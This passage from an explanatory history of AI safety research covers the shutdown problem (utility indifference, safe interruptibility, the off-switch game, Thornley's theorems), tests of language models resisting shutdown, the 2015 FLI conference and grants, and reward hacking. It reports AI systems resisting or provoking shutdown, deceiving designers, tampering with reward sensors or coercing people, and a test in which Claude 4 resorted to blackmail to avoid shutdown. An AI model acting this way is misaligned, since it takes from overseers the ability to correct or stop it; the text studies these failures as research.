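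2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any successor or subsystem that it builds also obeys the button.
5. In all other respects it pursues its normal goal.

The third condition is needed because a machine whose goal is to be off might, if it cannot reach the button, do deliberate damage so that people press it. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson think this risk is manageable. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), they propose giving an AI the goal of being off, because such a system would shut itself down rather than harm anyone if it worked out how to escape human control.

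Soares and colleagues considered two obvious shortcuts and rejected both. The first is to penalize the agent for deceiving people or tampering with the shutdown button. The agent would still gain by misleading its makers, so it would search for ways to do so that their definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compared this penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. The second is to make the agent uncertain about its own goal, an idea that researchers at Berkeley soon developed much further.

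### Compensation for shutting down

The proposal that Soares and colleagues examined most closely goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it was turning against people. A very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator or the person, but it would have no motive to do so if the explosion made no difference to its utility.

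Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 from running normally and 4 from shutting down. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and disabling the button lowers the agent's utility by 1.

- leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7
- disable it: 10 − 1 = 9

The agent disables the button. Now the designers add a compensation of 6 that it receives whenever it shuts down:

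- leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (4 + 6) = 10
- disable it: 9

The motive to interfere has gone. The amount has to be exactly right, because a compensation of 10 would make shutdown worth 14, and the agent would then try to bring it about. It also has to change with the agent's prospects. If a stroke of luck raised the value of running to 50, a compensation of 6 would be far too small. Soares and colleagues therefore define it separately for each action a:

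compensation(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a]

They proved that an agent with this utility function shuts down on command and will not give up any utility merely to change the chance that the button is pressed. Unfortunately, it also will not give up any utility to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the button would lower its utility by 0.1. If it skips this work, a shutdown would leave the machines running out of control, which lowers the utility of shutdown from 4 to −90.

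- safe machines: 9.9 if nobody presses, and 4 + 5.9 = 9.9 if someone does
- unsafe machines: 10 if nobody presses, and −90 + 100 = 10 if someone does

The compensation grows to cover the damage, so the agent saves itself the 0.1. For the same reason, it would not repair a broken button. The design therefore fails the fourth condition.

The proposal also gives the agent a reason to have its button pressed when its luck is bad. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 on heads and nothing on tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin came up heads, so the agent values running at 10, and the compensation gives it the same 10 for shutting down. It therefore expects 10 either way and builds the arm. In more serious cases, an agent that cannot reach its button might commit itself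 to doing something destructive whenever its luck is bad, so that people shut it down. Soares and colleagues noticed that this resembles evidential decision theory, which also values actions as evidence of good outcomes, and suggested that a better account of counterfactuals might fix it. They expected the machinery problem to be harder because it comes from the compensation itself.

Later results have not solved that problem. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can make an agent follow shutdown instructions, but only under several assumptions. One is that the agent's earlier actions always leave people able to stop it and anything it has built, which is most of what the fourth condition was meant to secure. *Absolutist AI* (2023) judged that research on corrigibility had reached "something of an impasse". It proposes an agent that would prefer to stay on but has a strict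 duty not to interfere with the button. Such an agent has a motive to look for loopholes in its duties, so its designers still have to specify those duties precisely and successfully train the agent to follow them.

### Interruptions during training

Soares and colleagues assumed an agent that already understands what its button does. A much simpler system could learn to avoid interruptions without understanding them. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which deals with reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward.

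Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 10 for cleaning a lobby and 7 for cleaning a corridor. Its operators interrupt half of its trips to the lobby because visitors are arriving, and it receives no reward for those trips. The average reward for the lobby is therefore 5, so the robot may learn to prefer the corridor. That preference would be harmless, but the same process could teach a robot to work wherever its operators can't see it.

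Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Sarsa estimates a step's value from what the program actually did next, so the forced stops reduce its estimate for the lobby to 5. Q-learning uses the best action available next, even if the program did something else, so its estimate stays at 10. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already "safely interruptible", meaning that interruptions do not teach it to avoid further interruptions. They also proved that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property, and showed how to make idealised learners, which no real computer could run, safely interruptible.

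*Interruptibility*, a wiki entry that Yudkowsky edited in 2017, describes the general method roughly as updating the program after an interruption as if it had received the reward it expected. This is Armstrong's compensation applied to learning, and it seems to have the same gap, because a program that learns as though interruptions didn't exist has no reason to keep its off switch working. Although building a button was never the hard part, newspapers reported the work as Google's big red button for stopping dangerous AI.

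### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley looked for a reason a machine might have to keep its off switch working. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what the human wants. This setup is a special case of a wider approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The robot moves first. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or switch the robot off.

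Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its act being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −10. The human knows the actual value and chooses rationally.

- act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- let the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the human stops the act exactly when it would do harm. The robot needs no compensation for a shutdown because it treats the human's decision as information about its own goal.

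The advantage shrinks if the human makes mistakes. Let p be the probability that the act is good and e the probability that the human chooses wrongly, either by blocking a good act or allowing a bad one. Acting at once is then worth 20p − 10, and deferring is worth 10p − 10e.

| Probability that the act is good | Human error rate | Act at once | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 10% | 2 | 5 |
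| 60% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 95% | 10% | 9 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 |

Deferring beats acting only if e, the human's error rate, is less than 1 − p, the robot's estimate of its own chance of being wrong. At 60% confidence, the robot defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but at 95% that limit falls to 5%. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, even to a human who never errs.

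The 50% row represents a human who chooses at random. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues point out that "Corrigibility" treats the button in much this way, as an event with a fixed probability regardless of the act's value. A robot that models its switch this way never does better by deferring than by choosing for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

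Critics at MIRI raised a more basic objection, which became known as the problem of fully updated deference. The robot defers because the human knows something that it doesn't. As it learns more about human preferences, the human has less to tell it, and eventually it has no reason to defer. This does no harm if it has learned the right preferences, because it will do what people want anyway. But its designers also had to tell it what counts as evidence about those preferences, and they may have got that wrong.

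Soares and colleagues gave an early example of this in 2015. An agent has to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and its designers trust that they can tell it if they are dissatisfied. The agent is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it investigates. It still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it never doubted that satisfaction was the right goal. In terms of the game, it has become 99.9% sure that its act is good by the standard it was given, and it attributes the objection to human error.

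The arithmetic still holds, but the objection limits the result to mistakes the designers foresaw well enough to include in the robot's uncertainty. An off switch is most valuable for mistakes they did not foresee.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley asks which assumptions make the original problem hard. He proves three theorems that cover more kinds of agent than the expected-utility maximisers studied in 2015. He calls this approach "constructive decision theory" because it uses the tools of decision theory to design agents rather than to judge whether people are rational.

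His first theorem concerns agents with a few apparently harmless properties, including consistent preferences, the ability to think at least one step ahead, and a preference for better odds of the outcomes they prefer. They also care about tampering with the shutdown button only because of its results. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the future in which it keeps running, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the future in which it is off.

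The second theorem shows that an agent will rarely lack a preference between the two. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and for a given run length it prefers to find more. That gives 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between a short run with 4 facts and a long run with 2, it will prefer a long run with 3 to that short run. It therefore has a reason to interfere with the button in at least 30 of the 36 cases.

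The third theorem addresses the hope that interference will require too great a sacrifice to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent prefers finding 4 facts today and 8 tomorrow to finding 5 on each day. Suppose it also prefers finding 5 on each day to finding 5 today and being shut down tomorrow. It must then prefer the first option to the last, so it will accept a loss today to be running tomorrow. Useful agents need patience, and the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice.

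In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the proofs but denies that they establish much about catastrophe. His main objection is that the first theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the pavement, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes may also dislike disobeying them. That dislike would violate Thornley's condition that the agent does not care about tampering in itself.

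Thornley had anticipated part of this, arguing that tampering with a button is a complicated notion and that nobody could check whether training had instilled a strong and general enough aversion to it. Thorstad replies that we need this special aversion only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe even after an emphatic warning, which is a much stronger assumption than imperfect alignment.

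Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show that real systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. They are still useful to designers, who want a guarantee that holds even if the agent has learned bad values. Treating a shutdown request as evidence gives an agent reason to comply only if it expects the person to be right, which is also the weakness of the off-switch game.

Other theorems are based on counting the goals that would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. Building on work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation will probably avoid shutdown. If a set of rewards makes being off the best outcome, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for another state that the agent can keep returning to produces a set under which a sufficiently patient agent would stay on. If there are nine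 such states, and each of them and the off state is equally likely to have the highest reward, the agent will choose to be off only one time in ten.

This assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. Thorstad considers that implausible, since a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because its training didn't include one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to Turner's own theorems, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values is little evidence of how that agent will behave.

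### Agents that don't mind how long they run

Thornley thought completeness was the condition worth giving up. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. They can't value pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, because then they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences between many pairs of equally long runs, but to lack a preference in this way between any two runs of different lengths. In practice, lacking a preference means that the agent picks between the lengths at random.

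Under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down. Suppose it has a 65% chance of shutting down early with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of shutting down late with a score of 9. It could spend effort to raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but this would lower its score by 2 in either case.

- do nothing: 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1
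- delay shutdown: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5

An ordinary maximiser spends effort to delay shutdown, but Thornley's agent refuses because the effort would leave it worse off no matter when shutdown comes. This holds even if the agent has a bad goal, such as making paperclips. Thornley recommends the method as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an AI either good values or a reliable dislike of resisting shutdown.

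The proposal abandons the consistency that Omohundro started from. An agent with such gaps in its preferences might swap mint with chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint, which it likes less than mint with chips. To avoid such losses, it might want to fill the gaps. Thornley answers that it can avoid them by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call that irrational, but a designer only needs the agent to be able to do it.

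*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the off-switch game's approach. The human sends the machine a message with a shutdown instruction and information about what she wants done. One condition is that preferences about the task and about shutdown do not depend on each other.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested Thornley's proposal by giving systems less reward when they repeatedly chose runs of the same length. Simple agents trained this way to collect coins in a grid did 11% or 17% better on unfamiliar grids than conventionally trained agents, depending on the algorithm, when compared on runs of equal length. The researchers also trained four fairly small language models, and corrected those results on 7 October 2026 because the order of the answer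 options had partly produced some of the earlier figures. In the corrected results, all four models became less willing to give something up to influence when shutdown happens. They chose to do so 5 to 20 percentage points less often than conventionally trained models, and 17 to 27 points less often where there was little to gain.

These are reductions in small models' stated choices, so they are early evidence at most. Thorstad also objects to the loss of performance. In one of his examples, an agent can press a button that gives it more time to collect coins. A conventional agent presses it, but Thornley's agent does so only half the time, even if the extra time would be worth a thousand coins, so its performance can fall arbitrarily far below what was possible. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves this loss out. The loss may be tolerable where people decide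 how long a system runs, since they can leave it on. It would be more serious for a machine that has to maintain itself, for instance by recharging its battery.

### What tests of language models have found

Until about 2025, this debate was almost entirely about hypothetical agents. Researchers have since reported that some language models resist shutdown in artificial tests. In a fictional office scenario, for example, Anthropic's Claude 4 resorted to blackmail to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad reviews a test of thirteen leading models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which he considers the most comprehensive. The three most capable models usually carried on with their task despite a warning that they were about to be shut down. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown almost eliminated this behaviour in two of the three, but worked much less well on the third.

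Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much from this. The evidence came from a single study of a single task with nothing serious at stake, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. The results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Researchers at Google DeepMind also suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models had a task to finish and no clear indication that obeying the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers clarified what the models should do, the resistance disappeared in all three models they tested.

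If ambiguous instructions explain the resistance, these models did not fear shutdown or want to survive, but Omohundro's argument requires neither. A language model that ignores a shutdown order to finish its task behaves much like his chess robot. The effect of clearer instructions is harder to explain with his argument, because a machine with a fixed goal would not stop resisting when the order was clearer. These models seem to have learned both to follow instructions and to complete tasks, and which they do when the two conflict depends on the wording.

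That is reassuring about situations in which people have time to give a clear order and explain it, but less so about emergencies, when orders may be hasty or conflict with earlier ones. The tested models also date from 2025, and companies have since released far more capable ones. And a model's obedience to a clear order doesn't guarantee that whatever it builds will obey the order too, a condition that utility indifference failed to meet in 2015.

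## The 2015 conference, open letter and grants

At the end of 2014, a few people at MIRI and FHI were doing most of the research on existential risk from AI. Mainstream AI researchers had either ignored the subject or, like the AAAI panel of 2009, been sceptical of it. A new organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), set out to involve these researchers. MIT physicist Max Tegmark was its president, Jaan Tallinn was a co-founder, and volunteers did nearly all the work. In the first seven months of 2015, FLI held a conference, published an open letter and completed what Open Philanthropy called the first formal grant competition in the field.

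### A weekend in Puerto Rico

The conference took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. *Making a Difference* (2015), an annual report by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), states that 79 people took part and that Tallinn paid for the whole event. FLI admitted no journalists, and nobody could repeat what a participant had said without that person's permission.

Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists among the organisers all three founders of DeepMind, both chairs of the 2009 panel (Horvitz and Selman), and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The four main sessions covered jobs and the economy, how and when people might build human-level AI, law and ethics, and the question "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, spoke in the session on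 the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky and Vinge joined DeepMind's Shane Legg on its panel. Researchers who doubted Good's argument could discuss other topics, such as who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes.

### The letter and Musk's ten million dollars

An open letter followed within days. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, reported over 70 signatories, and by the end of the year there were more than 8,600. The letter itself, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, lists the best-known signatories, including DeepMind's founders; the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun; Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI; and research leaders at Google, Microsoft, Facebook and IBM. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares, Stephen Hawking and Musk also signed.

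The signatories of the open letter recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, so someone who thought an intelligence explosion was science fiction could agree with every sentence. The signatures therefore do not measure how many researchers took existential risk seriously, though they do show that prominent researchers no longer minded appearing on the same list as Yudkowsky.

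Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research. *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the grants, presents the letter as the reason for his gift: he saw that leading researchers thought AI safety was important, and he agreed. But Musk had spoken at the conference and was already an adviser to CSER, so the letter probably affected the timing and form of his donation more than his interest in the subject.

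### Four problems at two distances

The letter came with a longer list of research topics, which Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI wrote with advice from people at the conference. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) divides the topics into short-term and long-term research. The short-term part begins with economics, law and ethics, including unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons. It then covers computer science under four headings, each for a way people can fail to get the system they want. The long-term part applies the same headings to systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

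| Problem | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its formal requirements? | Prove that a self-driving car keeps to set limits | Prove the same of a system that rewrites itself many times |
| Validity: do the requirements describe what people want? | Notice a badly chosen goal | Let a system learn values that nobody can fully write down |
| Security: can an outsider manipulate the system? | Remove bugs that hackers could exploit | Build a "container" for an AI that may itself be the attacker |
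| Control: can people step in once it is running? | Return control of a car to its driver safely | Build systems that do not resist shutdown |

Verification and validity are easy to confuse. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". A system with a correct proof can still cause harm if φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. By repeatedly dumping the same kilogram of dirt and cleaning it up ten times, the robot scores ten kilograms but leaves the floor no cleaner than after the first round. No proof can expose this error, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare ψ with.

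Much of MIRI's agenda reappears in the long-term part. Russell and colleagues cite it when they list logical uncertainty, agents embedded in their environment, and corrigibility as worthwhile topics. They argue that a modest investment makes sense even if the probability of superintelligence is merely non-negligible, just as a homeowner insures against an unlikely fire. Experts can also be wrong when they dismiss a technology. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

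The insurance argument justifies spending some money, but it doesn't show which research will reduce the risk. Russell and colleagues use the same four headings twice, suggesting that progress on today's systems will carry over to far more capable ones. That is plausible for finding bugs and detecting unfamiliar situations. It is less plausible for control, because the long-term worry is about systems that have a reason to resist human control, whereas a car has no reason to keep its driver from taking the wheel.

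### How the panel chose

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) relied on the same assumption in its call for proposals. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) gave priority to research that would keep AI beneficial even if AI greatly surpassed its abilities at the time, but work on near-term problems also qualified if it was likely to be an important first step. FLI wanted to pay for research that would otherwise not happen, and told applicants that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from the usual American sources, such as the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA.

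Applicants sent a summary of 300 to 500 words by 1 March. Those the panel invited then sent a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these proposals in confidence, and a panel then ranked them. Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about 6% of that amount.

Musk allowed FLI to spend only $6 million of his donation on this round, spread evenly over three years. The even spread caused trouble because many projects were shorter. For example, a one-year project costing $300,000 would use that much of the first year's $2 million but leave $300,000 unused in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which allowed the panel to fund more proposals and made the short ones easier to accommodate. Its programme officer, Howie Lempel, also helped spread the budgets of about ten projects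 over three years.

Dario Amodei, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, and 10 advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, though it was not certain, that those 10 would have failed without him. Four won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either failed or withdrew. Other reviewers had to approve the four winners in the second round, so his support alone did not secure their grants.

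The panel preferred many small grants to a few large ones. FLI had invited requests for roughly $100,000 to $500,000, but then told finalists they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000. Ten of the 32 research grants were below that figure. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing because so little money hardly justified writing a long proposal. They stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why deep learning, on which nearly all of today's leading AI systems depend, was under-represented. Judging by the published summaries, only two projects centred on it: Fuxin Li's study of when a deep network is going to be wrong ($121,642) and Kaj Sotala's attempt to teach networks moral concepts ($20,000). Together they received about 2% of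 the money.

### Where the money went

The grant amounts FLI published add up to $6.7 million, although the totals it gave range from $6.5 million to $7.1 million. The projects fall roughly into ten groups, and several could belong to more than one.

| Kind of project | Grants | Amount | Led by, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for long-term AI policy | 1 | $1,500,000 | Bostrom |
| Robustness, security and explanation | 6 | $1,009,581 | Liang, Dietterich, Veloso |
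| Learning what people want, and human oversight | 5 | $739,689 | Russell, Evans, Christiano |
| Ethical rules for machines | 3 | $675,000 | Rossi, Conitzer, Weld |
| Law, weapons, the economy and research ethics | 5 | $655,210 | Roff, Asaro, Wellman |
| Self-reference, self-improvement and stable goals | 4 | $581,800 | Fallenstein, Kumar, Steunebrink |
| Verification and guaranteed accuracy | 3 | $550,813 | Ermon, Platzer, Aiken |
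| Conferences and training | 4 | $448,807 | Wallach, Salamon |
| Forecasting and planning | 4 | $293,930 | Cotton-Barratt, Baum, Grace |
| Many AI systems interacting | 2 | $250,000 | Parkes, Weller |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | |

Bostrom's centre, a joint venture between Oxford and Cambridge, received 22% of the total. It was meant to develop policies for governments and companies before anyone built AI that surpassed people in most domains, because such policies might take decades to implement. The forecasting grants were small, and included $100,000 for Seth Baum's models of how superintelligence might lead to catastrophe and $49,310 for AI Impacts, which later surveyed AI researchers.

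Few projects addressed existential risk directly. Nine were mainly about AI that would match or surpass people: Bostrom's centre, the four on forecasting and planning, and the four on self-reference, self-improvement and stable goals. They received $2.4 million, or 35% of the total, of which the eight besides the centre shared $876,000, or 13% of the total. Russell, Owain Evans of Oxford and Paul Christiano also had much more capable systems in mind, and counting their three projects raises the share from 35% to 45%. Most of the remaining 25 were about problems that would exist even if AI never reached human level. For instance, Michael Wellman studied whether trading programs could destabilise financial markets, and Heather Roff studied what "meaningful human control" of a weapon should require.

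This mix was partly deliberate. Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to know which kinds of research would matter, and wanted experts from many fields to try different approaches. But most of the money could reduce the chance of human extinction only indirectly, by improving methods that researchers would later apply to more dangerous systems or by drawing people into the field.

### From proposals to papers

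The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* contains the proposals and a list of publications, so readers can compare what some grantees proposed with what they published.

Russell received $342,727, the largest grant after Bostrom's. He proposed to extend inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out someone's goals by watching what they do. The usual version assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching. In Russell's version, the person and the machine are partners who both do well only if the person gets what they want, but only the person knows what that is. The person therefore has a reason to teach the machine, and might do a task in a slow and obvious way to help it learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented this approach, the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning behind the off-switch game, at a leading machine-learning conference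 in 2016. Russell had published on learning goals from behaviour in 1998, so the grant did not create this line of research, but the 2016 work closely matches the proposal.

Evans received $227,212 to work on a related problem. A machine that assumes people always choose what is best for them will infer that someone who keeps postponing a medical check-up doesn't care about their health. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), he and his colleagues included false beliefs and procrastination in the machine's model of the person, so that it could infer a preference the person often failed to act on. The method needs a correct model of human error to distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference.

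At Stanford, Percy Liang received $255,160 to develop systems that detect when they are likely to fail. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision* (2016), by Fereshte Khani and colleagues, describes a program that considers every model consistent with its training data. It answers only if they all agree, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. Its answers are certain to be correct if the true model is among those it considers. The proof is sound, but it depends on what the priorities document calls an assumption φ, which the real world may not satisfy.

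MIRI's main grant, $250,000 to Benja Fallenstein, had a less predictable outcome. The proposal listed better toy models of corrigible agents first, followed by embedded agents and cooperation between agents. The best-known result was logical induction, which the proposal did not mention by name. Critch's theorem about cooperation between programs with limited resources fit one of the stated aims. FLI's list includes Orseau and Armstrong's paper on safely interruptible agents, but they worked at DeepMind and FHI. The only item on it by MIRI's staff with corrigibility in its title is a short online note by Jessica Taylor. Basic research often succeeds somewhere unexpected, so the grant was not a failure, but it did not bring a working off switch much closer.

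### Open Philanthropy's assessment in 2017

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the programme's first year and a half. By FLI's count, the programme had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The paper count may be too high. FLI's list also has 43 entries, but at least five of them are technical reports, working papers or preprints, and one dates from 2013, before the programme existed. The workshop count includes both workshops that grantees ran and workshops where they gave a talk.

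Open Philanthropy tried to assess what its grant had achieved. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cut-off when it decided to contribute. After a year, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy was not sure that all eight depended on its grant, because the panel might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other budgets.

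Dewey, who by then ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, sorted many of the projects by their likely value:

- Four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine others were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and would probably not have happened without the programme.
- Six concerned policy and strategy. Some of them would probably have gone ahead anyway, and Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded any of them.
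- Eight went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They would have been somewhat likely to do similar work regardless.
- Two paid for training in rational thinking, which Open Philanthropy valued and later funded separately.

These groups cover at most 29 projects, so at least eight have no verdict. Dewey had little confidence in his judgements because he had not examined the projects in depth. He had also helped to write the research priorities and run the competition, and FLI's staff reviewed the assessment before publication, so its criticisms are more credible than its praise.

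The main criticism was that researchers might relabel work they would have done anyway as AI safety. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that they would do this without trying to identify or solve open problems in controlling AI, though it named no one. The publication list includes papers on counting the solutions to logical formulas, on differential privacy and on game-tree search. These look like ordinary computer science, but their titles don't show whether the work was relabelled. Stefano Ermon had openly proposed to make probabilistic reasoning more reliable by proving limits on its errors, and better counting methods serve that purpose. It is unclear whether he needed FLI's money to do this. FLI had tried to prevent relabelling by asking for work that ordinary funders would reject, but it also accepted work on near-term problems, which ordinary funders often like.

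The small budgets made relabelling more likely. Many projects were to last three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. A professor could easily add that amount to an existing research group's budget but couldn't build a new group with it.

### What would have happened anyway

Much of the research had begun before FLI's conference. MIRI had published its agenda a month earlier, DARPA was already funding formally verified software, and Bas Steunebrink's project on self-improving systems continued work that his collaborators had described in 2013. Interest was also rising. Bostrom's book was on the bestseller lists, and Horvitz's programme at Stanford included loss of control among its topics. Deep learning was improving quickly, which would eventually have led AI researchers to ask how to make their systems reliable.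 Grants can speed up such work, but they don't deserve credit for all 43 papers.

The programme also drew heavily on people who were already involved. Thirteen of the 37 project leaders appear in the conference's group photograph, and those thirteen received about half the money. Open Philanthropy's assessment does not compare the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, which would be the best way to measure the effect of the grants.

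There is some evidence that the open letter and grants influenced other funders. Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell argued for including wording similar to FLI's in one of NSF's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have somewhat more influence on government funders than it had thought. It also suspected a link between the grants and DARPA's programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence of one.

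The grants probably made the most difference by getting people to work together who otherwise would not have. In June 2016 a programme grant supported a workshop on reliable machine learning at one of the field's main conferences. Its six organisers were Dietterich, Liang, Jacob Steinhardt, Adrian Weller, and MIRI's Critch and Taylor. The first four each led an FLI-funded project, and MIRI held two. Eighteen months earlier, a MIRI researcher would have had little chance of running such an event with Dietterich, the president of AAAI.

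## The machine-learning agendas of 2016 and the dispute over formal foundations

In June 2016, the same month as that workshop, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a research agenda about the failures of ordinary machine learning. Three of them (Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt) had taken part in FLI's programme. Berkeley researchers and MIRI also published proposals that year for connecting long-term risk to existing methods. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy was asking experts whether MIRI's older, more mathematical work would help at all.

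### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Accidents can happen because the designers give a system the wrong objective, because they know the right objective but cannot evaluate it often enough, or because the system learns badly even with the right objective. Most of the paper's examples involve an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

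Negative side effects occur when an objective leaves out something its designers care about. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across an office and loses a point for every second it takes. If going around a vase takes an extra second, the robot scores one point more by knocking the vase over. Its designers could subtract points for broken vases, but they can't list everything else in an office that a robot might ruin.

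A more general remedy is to penalise change itself. But if the penalty depends on how far the room differs from its original state, the robot will also resist changes that other people make. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. That is better, but standing still isn't harmless for a robot that is halfway through lifting something heavy. The result also depends on how the program describes the world, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing. They also considered penalising the robot's power to affect things. But a standard measure of such power counts a switch that cuts off electricity to a million homes as a single bit, and under this penalty a robot might smash a vase just to remove the option of breaking it later.

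Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If a cleaning robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If the reward depends on how many messes it cleans up, it can make more of them. If designers reward heavy use of bleach because it goes together with good cleaning, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target.

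Amodei and colleagues traced such cases to general causes, not just careless design. For example, sensors are imperfect, and some physical device has to compute the reward, so a capable robot could tamper with that device. If a person gives the reward, the robot could gain by coercing that person. The proposed remedies were all partial. A cap on the reward discourages strategies that chase extremely high scores, but it doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes. Designers can also deliberately leave a loophole open and watch whether the system uses it, though a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap, avoid it, and do something harmful but less obvious.

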